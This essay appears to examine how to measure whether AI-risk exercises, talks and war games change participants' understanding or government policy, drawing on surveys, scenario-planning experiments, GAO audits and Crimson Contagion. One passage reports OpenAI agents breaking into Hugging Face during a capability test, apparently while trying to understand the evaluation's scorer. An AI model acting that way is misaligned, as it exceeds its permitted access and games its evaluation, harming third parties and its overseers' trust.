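Causal maps can measure either agreement or understanding, depending on whether participants draw their own map or another participant's. In an invented example, a sceptic draws the route to catastrophe with 8 arrows and a pessimist draws it with 10, and 4 arrows appear on both maps. A simple similarity score divides the number of shared arrows by the number of distinct arrows across the two maps, which gives 4/(8 + 10 − 4), or about 0.29. If neither participant changes their mind during the workshop, the score stays at 0.29, which makes the workshop look as if it achieved nothing.

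But suppose the organisers also asked the sceptic to draw the pessimist's map. In the morning the sceptic draws 6 arrows and gets 3 right, for a score of 3/13, or 0.23. In the evening the sceptic draws 9 and gets 8 right, for a score of 8/11, or 0.73. The sceptic now understands the pessimist's view better, even though the two disagree as much as before.

In a written version of the test, each participant argues the other side's case in a paragraph. Judges then try to tell these paragraphs from ones written by people who hold the view. If the judges do no better than chance, the writers know the position well. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate might have struggled with this test, since they left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list.

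Organisers should keep their own diagram off the wall while people answer, or participants may simply copy it.

### Five participants and three averages

Measuring convergence in probability estimates takes more care than it seems. Suppose five participants start a workshop with estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% for an existential catastrophe, and finish with 2%, 4%, 6%, 15% and 30%.

The mean falls from 15.2% to 11.4%, while the median rises from 5% to 6%. An organiser could truthfully report that the workshop made participants less worried, by citing the mean, or more worried, by citing the median.

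Percentages also make large relative changes at the bottom of the scale look small. The most sceptical participant now thinks a catastrophe is twenty times as likely, yet this adds less than two percentage points. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The five participants start at −6.91, −4.60, −2.94, −1.39 and 0, and end at −3.89, −3.18, −2.75, −1.73 and −0.85. The average rises from −3.17 to −2.48, equivalent to a rise from 4.0% to 7.7%, so the group's estimate nearly doubles by this third reasonable average.

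The standard deviation of the log-odds falls from 2.71 to 1.20, so the group's estimates have converged. The last column of the table shows a different group, which starts with the same estimates but hears a speaker who triples everyone's odds.

| | Before | After the workshop | After the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 50% | 2, 4, 6, 15, 30% | 0.3, 2.9, 13.6, 42.9, 75% |
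| Mean | 15.2% | 11.4% | 26.9% |
| Median | 5% | 6% | 13.6% |
| Standard deviation, percentage points | 21.0 | 11.5 | 31.7 |
| Standard deviation, log-odds | 2.71 | 1.20 | 2.71 |
| Highest odds divided by lowest | 999 | 21 | 999 |

If a speaker triples every participant's odds of an AI existential catastrophe, the speaker has persuaded everyone without bringing their views closer together. The factor applies to odds because tripling a probability of 50% would give 150%. People who give the same evidence the same weight should all multiply their odds by the same amount, so a group would respond this way if the speaker taught them all one new fact and left their other disagreements alone. Measured in percentage points, though, their views can seem to have moved further apart.

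By the same measure, the median odds in the institute's debate went from about 333 times apart to about 208 times apart, a small change on that scale.

Someone who answers 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so the form should ask "one chance in how many?" instead of asking for a percentage. If the organisers recruited people because their first answers were extreme, some narrowing will happen even without a workshop. A person who wrote 50% on an unusually gloomy day, for example, will probably write something lower the next time. A comparison group that answers the same questions twice without attending the workshop would show how much of the narrowing comes from this effect.

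### When the numbers meet and the reasons part

Participants' risk estimates can become more similar even as their reasons become less similar. The invented participants below split their risk between two mutually exclusive routes, so the figures add up.

| | Misuse | AI takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant, before | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Second participant, before | 8% | 16% | 24% |
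| First participant, after | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Second participant, after | 1% | 9% | 10% |

The gap between the totals fell from 20 points to zero, but the participants came to agree less about where the risk lies. At the start, the first split the risk evenly between the two routes and the second put a third of it on misuse, so their divisions overlapped by 83%. By the end, one was worried almost entirely about terrorists and the other almost entirely about machines, and the overlap was 20%.

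Asking for the estimate by route takes perhaps two more minutes per person. Asking for a sentence on why each number changed takes a little longer and is probably more useful, because without it nobody can tell whether the first participant learned something about viruses or just deferred to the second.

### The Harvard book talk

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, give unusually complete before-and-after figures for an audience that heard the case for AI risk. The event, held at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, was a talk and discussion. Unlike in a scenario exercise, nobody took a role, made a decision or worked through a possible future. The figures are still a useful baseline, because a scenario exercise ought to achieve more than an hour of talking can.

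Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing on counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align than older kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

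About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 who did both. The survey asked:

- how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded, with seven ranges to choose from;
- how confident respondents were in that answer, on a scale from 1 to 5;
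- whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war;
- what they did for a living, and, in the second survey only, how much they had already heard about the subject.

The median answer to the first question moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

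Newcomers moved most:

| Already familiar with the subject | Respondents | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Mean change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more respondent had heard nothing at all. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to take in the counterarguments. They may be right, but the whole expert effect comes from two people. Another possibility is that the experts had heard everything before and two of them wavered between neighbouring boxes.

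Before the event, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. Afterwards there was a modest negative correlation (−0.25), meaning that people who knew more tended to give lower estimates. The event seems to have persuaded people but also opened a small gap between newcomers and experts.

Respondents' mean confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02, with the largest increase (0.80) among those who had known only a little. Those whose risk estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence, which Kestin and Soares read as a sign of greater clarity. Listening to one good speaker could equally have produced this pattern. No question tested whether respondents could explain the argument or the case against it.

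Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to attend a talk with that title are not typical. The attendees' median answer before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked nearly the same question. In a national poll that year, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement about global priority, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Kestin and Soares also note that some respondents may have felt they ought to give a higher number after such a talk, even anonymously.

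The study had no control group, so its figures can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of the setting or of being asked twice. The second survey came straight after the event, so it couldn't show whether the change lasted. Soares was also promoting the book, gave the talk and helped write the study. These limits don't make the figures wrong, but a comparison with a sceptic's book talk would help interpret them. If newcomers there moved down by 12 points, that would suggest newcomers tend to follow the speaker.

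The survey's answer ranges can also hide large changes in low estimates, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy it. The lowest range was "under 5%", so the participant in the earlier example who went from 0.1% to 2% would have ticked the same box both times.

### Experiments on scenario planning

Scenario planning has a long history outside AI, but very few experiments have tested it. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 ways to create scenarios and notes that researchers have tested few of them. Some scholars distrust experiments on principle because they think a laboratory removes the complexity that scenarios are supposed to help with. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that doctors test each part of a treatment even when the parts work best together.

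Early experiments, which used students, produced conflicting results on whether scenarios make people more confident in their forecasts. In 1993 Schoemaker reported that MBA students became less confident after working with scenarios, giving wider ranges around their forecasts of things like profit margins. He thought that a tendency to find detailed stories convincing, similar to the one that inflated the totals in Tetlock's unpacking experiments, could offset people's overconfidence. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group about forecasts fifty years ahead, including the murder rate in Chicago. Schoemaker had no control group. His students also knew more about their subject, which may explain the difference.

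*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just worked through an elaborate procedure may well believe their decisions were good.

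The most useful study here is *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). It ran three workshops for American transport agencies, with experts from haulage companies, government and universities. The experts judged whether to build particular roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each first answered a questionnaire alone. The organisers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the kinds of employer in each group. The groups spent the morning on their own scenario and then answered again in some form. In the next session they considered all the scenarios together, and then they completed a last questionnaire.

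Overall confidence hardly changed. In the second workshop it averaged 0.811 before and 0.814 after. But experts changed either their recommendation or their confidence in it for 198 of their 285 judgments (69%), which a comparison of the averages alone would have missed.

More worryingly, the morning session seemed to shift experts' views to fit the single scenario their group had seen. When experts changed their minds about a project that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the project. When the group had found the project wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it. Part of this may be experts staying consistent with themselves, because their own votes decided which projects counted as useful. Still, an AI workshop that gives one breakout group a rogue superintelligence and another a technological plateau may leave the groups disagreeing more than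 before, unless they also work through each other's scenarios.

Experts who started with the highest confidence changed only about 36% of their judgments, compared with roughly 70% for everyone else. Some of that gap is an artefact, since someone already certain can't become more certain. Still, the participants with the most opposed views on AI are often the most certain, and they may be the least likely to change their minds.

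In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between four ways of funding 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and decide later. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and support for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. These shifts are encouraging if the aim is for scenarios to make officials keep their options open, as a trigger law does.

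The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The third workshop produced 351 pairs of answers, but each expert supplied 13 of them, and the significance tests treated every pair as if it came from a different person. There was also no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice, so the workshop's effect can't be separated from the changes people make anyway when they answer the same long questionnaire twice in a week.

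Derbyshire and colleagues failed to reproduce Schoemaker's result in their own experiment. This failure and the unchanged averages in the transport workshops make it doubtful that scenarios generally reduce overconfidence. There is somewhat better evidence that scenarios change people's choices. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a business game in which players had to abandon an old strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and so to switch to it. The exercise helped less when a player's old strategy had worked very well.

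All of these experiments studied confidence, bias or choice. None set out to test whether participants understood one another better, which is the main thing people hope for from an exercise on AI. It would help to record the reasons people give, as Phadnis and colleagues recommend, because a person may keep the same choice for a new reason, and a questionnaire about choices would not record that change.

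### What players of AI games learned

Intelligence Rising would be a good place to look for such evidence. CSER reports that the team behind the game included researchers in evaluation, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues said in 2025 that forthcoming work would discuss evaluations of the players. That work doesn't seem to have appeared yet. The form facilitators completed after a game records what happened in play, including a ranking of eleven themes such as espionage and military threats, but not what the players believed.

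An evaluation could use the differences in expertise between groups. In at least ten of the 43 games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. Other groups had only lay knowledge. If the Harvard pattern holds for games, the groups of professionals would barely change and the lay groups would change a good deal, so an average over all the games would depend mostly on who had booked a session.

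Before-and-after figures from other AI exercises are hard to find. Asking players afterwards whether they learned something gives some evidence, but people who enjoyed the exercise tend to say yes.

### Recording the evidence for and against

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind a person's view. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a remedy based on evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

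He starts with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, and one has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two sides don't have one, so as many as four could, and 4/6 is the Plausibility of a star. Someone who had to give a probability might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to ignorance, and it closes as you see more sides.

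Applied to AI, the method represents each expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. To get a probability, Lohn ignores I and divides C by C + N.

He then takes the two groups from the institute's debate, with their 0.1% and 25%, and shows that they could in principle have the same Belief:

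| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

If these were their real views, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree about the strength of the case against it. More arguments about how AI might kill everyone wouldn't address that disagreement. Based on the reasons participants gave, Lohn instead expects the concerned group to have a high C and the sceptics a high N.

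What an expert means by the remainder matters just as much when an official combines several opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance for both, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined Belief rises to 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%. If the rest is certainty that all will be well, both experts lean heavily against a catastrophe, and only 29% of their combined assessment is in conflict (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20). Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine such opinions, then gives a Belief of about 4%. Yager's rule, another standard method, gives 3% and counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Plausibility at 32%.

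Lohn advises officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

In a workshop, the extra questions could detect learning that a probability alone would miss. A participant who begins with C and N both at 0.1 and ends with both at 0.3 has a probability of 50% each time. But their ignorance has halved, from 0.8 to 0.4, and they now have three times as much evidence on each side.

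The method has drawbacks, some of which Lohn admits. The rules for combining opinions can give strange results, experts have less practice with these scales than with probabilities, and all the numbers are still estimates of something nobody knows. When ignorance is high, small changes in the answers can also greatly change the probability calculated from them. For someone with C at 0.001 and N at 0.003, the conversion gives 25%, and raising C to 0.002 makes it 40%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which is also defensible, would give about 50% in both cases. It therefore seems wiser to report the answers on evidence for and against as they are and to ask for the probability separately.

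### A trial that someone could run

A proper test of whether exercises improve shared understanding would not be especially difficult. Organisers would recruit equal numbers of sceptics and worried people, collect everyone's answers in writing, and then randomly assign them, in mixed groups of eight, to a four-hour exercise or a four-hour briefing. The briefing would present the same facts and threat models as the exercise and leave time for questions. The briefing has to be a serious alternative. An hour of talk shifted people's views at Harvard, so comparing the exercise with no event would show only that spending an afternoon on AI has some effect.

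The main outcome should be how well participants can state an opponent's model of the risk, and the organisers should commit to it in advance so that they can't pick whichever measure looks best. Each participant would describe the route by which the other side expects AI to lead to catastrophe, or to safety, before the session, straight after it and three months later. Two coders would mark the answers against accounts written by real opponents, without knowing who wrote an answer, when, or in which kind of session. Someone would first have to delete phrases that give this away, such as "when I was playing China". Participants could use the same form to give estimates for each route, list evidence for and against, and rank policies.

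The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each half of the trial needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the difference between the halves in standard deviations. For a medium-sized difference of 0.5, that is 63 people.

But people in the same session influence one another, so eight players don't provide eight independent results. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from which group a person was in. If ρ is 0.1, which is a guess, the factor is 1.7, and the 63 people needed for each format become 107. If a fifth of them ignore the follow-up survey, the organisers have to start with 134 for each format. With groups of eight,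 that means 17 exercises and 17 briefings, with 272 people in all. If ρ is 0.3, they would need 31 of each, so it would be worth running a small pilot to estimate ρ first.

Running seventeen exercises is manageable, since the AI Futures Project has run more than 30 and Intelligence Rising ran 43 in under four years. Finding 272 senior officials would be harder, because the three European exercises together had at most 60. A sensible first trial might use junior civil servants or people on policy courses, though their results may not carry over to the people who make the decisions, a caution Phadnis and colleagues give about student subjects. Sponsors who dislike giving half their guests only a briefing could invite that half back to play after the three-month survey is complete.

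A trial of this size would be much worse at detecting convergence. Spread is a property of a group, so each session yields one measurement, however many people attend. With 17 groups on each side, the organisers could reliably detect only a difference of nearly a full standard deviation between exercises and briefings. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take 63 groups on each side, or about 1,000 people in total. The same budget would cover more groups if each had only three or four people, but the exercise itself would be different with so few players.

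The three-month follow-up can also help a ministry plan its exercises. If players can state their opponents' case at the end of the exercise but have forgotten it three months later, the ministry would do better to hold a short exercise just before a decision than a large one every few years.

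## What happens to the results after an exercise

A ministry may be no better prepared three months after an exercise, even if its officials remember it well. Someone has to turn what they learned into a budget, a legal power, a stock of equipment or a practised plan. Emergency planners have a routine for doing this. The best public evidence of how that routine fails comes from American exercises on pandemics and biological attacks.

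### From a remark to a repair

In one of RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions, participants pointed out that the rogue AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks the government would need. Several people would have to act on that remark before it could help in a real emergency, and each should leave a record.

| Step | What happens to the remark | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | A notetaker writes it down | Dated notes of the session |
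| After-action report | The organisers decide that it matters and describe the gap | A finding |
| Assignment | A named office agrees to arrange backup communications by a certain date | An entry in a list of corrective actions |
| Money or authority | Somebody pays for the equipment or gives the office the legal power it lacks | A budget line, an order or a law |
| Repeat exercise | Organisers cut the telephones and see whether officials can still reach one another | A second after-action report |

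A think tank can complete only the first two steps by itself. RAND can recommend backup communications, but it can't order a department to buy them.

Even the notes from an exercise can be quite incomplete. During Crimson Contagion, a 2019 influenza exercise run by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), three of the 12 participating states indicated that they were unsure how the government would distribute vaccines and stockpiled supplies. At a meeting afterwards, nearly all 12 said they were unsure. Perhaps the other states had been too busy to mention it during the exercise, or perhaps they agreed only after someone else raised it. Private written answers before the meeting would have shown which explanation was right.

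### Where the chain breaks

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined exercises on anthrax attacks, influenza and animal diseases. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counts 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department or agency.

GAO could get after-action reports or similar documents for only 42 of the 74 exercises. In other cases, agencies said that nobody had written a report, that they couldn't find it, or that they didn't know who had the authority to release it. Fourteen of the 42 reports did not identify the capabilities tested, so later planners would struggle to tell whether anyone had already checked a particular weakness.

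GAO then studied 19 reports closely, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks. They contained 507 findings, of which 225 concerned more than one department. Seventy of these described things that had gone well and 155 things to improve. More than two-thirds of the improvements involved coordinating the response (54) or sharing information (52), and the reports recorded problems of both kinds throughout the ten years.

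Follow-up usually seems to fail when corrective actions are assigned. Officials from four departments told GAO that no government-wide mechanism ensured that agencies carried out these actions. Each agency head is responsible for that agency's corrective actions, but when two departments each think the other is in charge, neither can fix the problem alone. A change of administration makes this worse because new leaders bring their own priorities. Many of the gaps that AI exercises reveal are of this kind, since shutting down a data centre or a fleet of robots could involve several departments and a private company.

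Some officials were more positive, saying that when one exercise exposes a problem, the next often covers it, and that preparedness had improved steadily since the 2009 influenza pandemic. They may be right. GAO did not check what had happened to each finding, and its 19 reports were not a representative sample. But it found the same broad problems again in the response to COVID-19.

GAO's attempts to fix the process itself also went badly. In February 2009 it asked three departments to review assessments of past outbreaks of diseases that spread between animals and people for common problems. It later closed that recommendation as not implemented. In 2021 it made four recommendations to each of four departments and asked the departments to work through two biodefence committees. Both committees ceased to exist under a new national strategy in 2022, and no other body took over their responsibilities.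 GAO therefore closed all 16 recommendations as "no longer valid".

The White House now leads this work and may have done some of what GAO wanted. But states and cities told GAO about problems with communication, vaccines and tests during the mpox response, much like those in earlier emergencies. GAO also found that HHS had no coordinated, department-wide programme for learning from its responses.

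### Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion is the best-known exercise whose lessons came too late. In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new influenza virus and carry it home. The exercise picked up the story 47 days after doctors identified the first American case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

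Evaluators kept logs at each site, players gave feedback afterwards, and the evaluation team compared their decisions with the existing plans. The main gaps were:

- HHS was supposed to lead the response, but it couldn't assign tasks to other departments and didn't have the money to pay them for help.
- HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other medical supplies.
- The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and world production would fall short too, so it couldn't count on imports.
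- States had trouble requesting supplies and didn't understand why the federal government turned some requests down.

The dates show how little time there was to act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–16 August 2019 | HHS runs the exercise |
| October 2019 | HHS completes a draft report |
| 9 December 2019 | The official in charge of the exercise signs the covering letter for the final report |
| January 2020 | HHS issues the final report |
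| Late January 2020 | COVID-19 cases begin to appear in the United States |
| 13 March 2020 | Federal agencies issue a pandemic plan adapted for COVID-19 |
| September 2020 | HHS releases the report in response to a freedom of information request |

Officials at HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that they had not been able to act on the findings before they had to respond to COVID-19. This is a fair excuse for the largest gaps, since Congress was unlikely to find $10 billion within five months in response to an exercise. But other findings looked much cheaper to fix, such as states' need for a standard report form and a clear channel for requests. An office that had HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) could have started on those about three months before the first American cases. Organisers could make this easier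 by sorting findings by whether they need a phone call, a budget or a law, and passing on the easy ones without waiting for the final report.

Lack of time also can't explain the older problems. After a 2010 anthrax exercise, the Department of Homeland Security had already noted that states and cities needed to know what information each federal agency would ask them for.

The exercise itself had gaps. It assumed that HHS would lead the response, partly because the law on federal disaster aid doesn't explicitly count an influenza pandemic as a major disaster. In the real emergency, HHS led for only weeks before the government moved overall leadership to FEMA in March 2020. The participants also hadn't practised bringing citizens home from abroad. When the first flight from Wuhan reached a quarantine facility, HHS's own agencies were confused about who was in charge.

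Other pandemic exercises had similar gaps. Reports on 28 of them identified the capabilities tested, and none included supply chain security, although shortages of protective equipment and Covid tests became one of the main problems of 2020. State officials told GAO that nobody had practised for a long emergency with high unemployment. A government could carry out every recommendation from such exercises and still be unprepared for problems their designers left out.

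HHS instructed recipients to share the report only with people who needed it and to keep it in a locked container. Some of its contents were presumably sensitive, but the restrictions also meant that outsiders who might have demanded fixes could not easily read it. The newspapers obtained the draft only after the pandemic had begun.

The exercise probably did help in one way, by giving participants experience of some of the problems they later faced during COVID-19. Government Technology reported that dozens of people from Connecticut's health department had taken part and that many of them were now leading the state's response to the pandemic. An exercise can influence a response in this way even if nobody reads the after-action report, although it would be hard to measure how much better the participants did as a result.

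### What would prove that an exercise caused a change

The plan that agencies issued in March 2020 included options for either HHS or FEMA to lead. Crimson Contagion had exposed the weakness of HHS's position a few months earlier, but the timing alone does not prove that the exercise led to the new option. The agencies were also dealing with a real pandemic that had exposed the same weakness, and both HHS and FEMA said that they had not managed to act on the exercise's findings beforehand.

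The timing of the exercise is not evidence of foresight either. GAO could identify the subject of 71 of the 74 exercises, and 22 of those dealt with natural influenza, an average of two a year for 11 years. A respiratory pandemic in almost any year would have followed an exercise that seemed to predict it.

To show that an exercise caused a change, someone would need four things:

- a record of the policy before the exercise
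- notes showing that the problem came up in play
- a decision, budget request or draft law that cites the finding
- some reason to think that officials weren't going to make the change anyway

The last is the hardest to get. A minister who already wants a new power may hold an exercise to win support for it. The minister might then introduce the power with an after-action report and a note thanking the participants, despite having made the decision months before. Drafts from before and after the exercise would help show what it added.

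Some people make a much larger claim about the influence of Proud Prophet, with much less evidence. The United States played this secret war game, designed by the economist Thomas Schelling, in June 1983. Players tried various ways of confronting the Soviet Union, including limited nuclear strikes, a nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, and attacks on Soviet leaders. Some credit the game with turning the Reagan administration away from ideas of fighting a limited nuclear war, but others dispute this.

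The public record can't settle the matter. The Defense Department declassified the after-action report with heavy redactions. War Room, a publication of the US Army War College, bases its account mainly on a book by Paul Bracken, a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber and an article by the journalist William Langewiesche. Bracken was the game's chronicler, and Karber helped create and run it. They know more about the game than almost anyone else who can talk about it, but people who worked on a game may be inclined to think it mattered.

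The policy before Proud Prophet, at least, is well documented. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger signed guidance in March 1982 that embraced the idea of a long nuclear war. In May, President Reagan signed a directive calling for "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". To show that the game changed this policy, someone would need a later document that dropped or weakened the commitment, and a memo or minutes connecting the change to the game.

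Even if a later document lacked that language, the change could have had other causes, such as cost, pressure from Congress or relations with Moscow. Officials might also have abandoned one of the ideas tried in the game, such as a demonstration strike, but kept the capability for a long war. The redacted passages may contain the missing evidence. For now, the claim is plausible but unproven, so it is a poor precedent for arguing that an AI exercise will change national strategy.

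### The 2024 AI exercise and its playbook

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an AI exercise on 13 June 2024 designed to contribute to a particular document. More than 50 AI experts from government agencies and technology companies took part for four hours, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. CISA ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings agencies and companies together to plan cyber defence.

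CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the agency held two exercises to find opportunities to share information, rules for contact between government and companies, and areas where the two could work together on AI security incidents. CISA planned to put the lessons into a playbook.

Clayton Romans, a senior official at the collaborative, told CyberScoop that part of the task was establishing a "lexicon" with companies new to the field and building mutual understanding between them and its older partners. He also pointed out that an attacker might compromise an AI system itself or threaten something an AI had created. If one company reports both as "AI incidents" and another reports only the first, the agency could easily misjudge what is happening.

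CISA (2025) released the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, about two weeks after the original target of the end of 2024. The playbook sets out voluntary processes for companies, agencies and foreign partners to share information about AI security, which closely match the aims of the exercises. This is a good result by the standard of most exercises, because readers can compare the finished product with what the organisers said they wanted.

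It's less clear how much the exercises contributed. CISA was already developing the playbook when the June exercise took place, so the exercise wasn't the reason it was created, though it may well have improved the contents. Comparing the final version with a draft from May 2024 would show whether participants had corrected a mistake or added a step, but CISA does not seem to have published such a draft.

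As of late 2026, it is unclear whether anyone uses the playbook, which was released in January 2025. CISA said the playbook's processes can protect organisations "if adopted", but did not require anyone to adopt them. There doesn't appear to be a public count of the companies that have done so, or a public account of an incident in which a company followed the playbook. That doesn't mean it has been abandoned, since companies may have good reasons to keep such reports confidential.

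CISA could find out at fairly low cost by asking its partners each year whether they have named a contact person, whether they have shared anything through the process, and how long a reply took. It could also run another exercise with the finished playbook, since the two exercises that informed it took place before its release and couldn't test the final version.

The playbook is also much narrower in scope than RAND's exercises, since it covers security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, but not existential risk. A company could follow every step and still not know who may order the shutdown of AI agents spreading through several countries. Fast information sharing would meet only one of a government's needs in such a crisis.

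### What the incidents of 2026 tested

Two real incidents in 2026 can be roughly compared with the warnings from the RAND and European exercises. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The other incident involved access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government in September.

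The Hugging Face attack supports the warning about attribution. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Although OpenAI could search its own records, a week passed between the end of the attack and this finding, which is about the time between the two turns of Robot Insurgency.

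But the attack didn't test whether uncertainty about the attacker could push a government towards war with the wrong country. The United States did not have to decide that week whether to mobilise against China, and the agents had an owner who could act to contain them.

Participants in Robot Insurgency had wanted to know what the rogue agents were trying to achieve. Outside investigators were able to answer a version of that question about the Hugging Face attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. It published this finding on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. Such an investigation is therefore possible, at least with the developer's cooperation, but a cabinet would need an answer far sooner during an emergency.

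Both incidents support the warning about developers' information, which was prominent in the European exercises. OpenAI identified its own agents in the July attack. In the Medicare case, the company learned of the access in one month and reported it to the government in the following calendar month, so the government received important information on the company's timetable. Based on the months alone, the delay could have been anywhere from a few days to most of two months, and it is unclear whether an earlier report would have prevented any harm.

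Escalation thresholds are harder to judge because neither incident clearly forced a cabinet to decide whether it faced a national crisis. A better test would be a series of smaller incidents over several weeks, none serious enough on its own to trigger an emergency.

| Warning from the exercises | What the 2026 incidents show |
|---|---|
| Identifying the attacker takes time | Borne out by Hugging Face |
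| Governments depend on what developers tell them | Borne out by both |
| Officials lack agreed thresholds for a crisis | Not clearly tested |
| Uncertainty about the attacker could lead to conflict with China | Not tested |
| Nobody can quickly shut down agents that have spread worldwide | Not tested |

Two confirmed warnings don't show that the exercises are good at predicting problems. Cybersecurity specialists knew long before 2025 that attribution is slow, and anyone who had dealt with a company after a data breach could have guessed that it might not report at once. The exercises deserve some credit for presenting these problems to people who might have to deal with them. Finding out whether those people responded better in 2026 would require records from inside the government.

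The Hugging Face attack was also close to the kind of incident CISA wrote its playbook for. We would learn more about the playbook by finding out whether either company used its process, whom they contacted and what happened next than by holding another four-hour discussion.

### Tracing government plans for an AI emergency

Governments will probably announce more AI crisis plans after a year like 2026, and some will resemble recommendations from exercises. That resemblance would be only weak evidence that the exercises influenced the plans. Almost any sensible plan would include better cyber defence and more government expertise, and a real attack gives officials a strong reason to want both, even if they have never attended an exercise.

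The available cases differ a good deal in how much they can show.

| Exercise | Documented result | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI exercises | A playbook that CISA had planned to base partly on their lessons | Which parts came from the exercises, and who uses it |
| RAND and European AI exercises | Published findings and recommendations | That a government changed a plan, budget or law because of them |
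| Crimson Contagion | A detailed report, and officials' statement that they had no time to act on it | How much the experience helped individual participants |
| Proud Prophet | A heavily redacted report and participants' accounts | That it changed nuclear policy |

More specific recommendations would be easier to trace. If a government set its threshold for declaring an AI emergency at exactly the level that participants in one exercise had proposed, and the explanatory notes cited that exercise, that would be strong evidence of the exercise's influence. A general promise to "improve coordination" would be hard to trace to any one exercise because it would fit the results of almost any of them.

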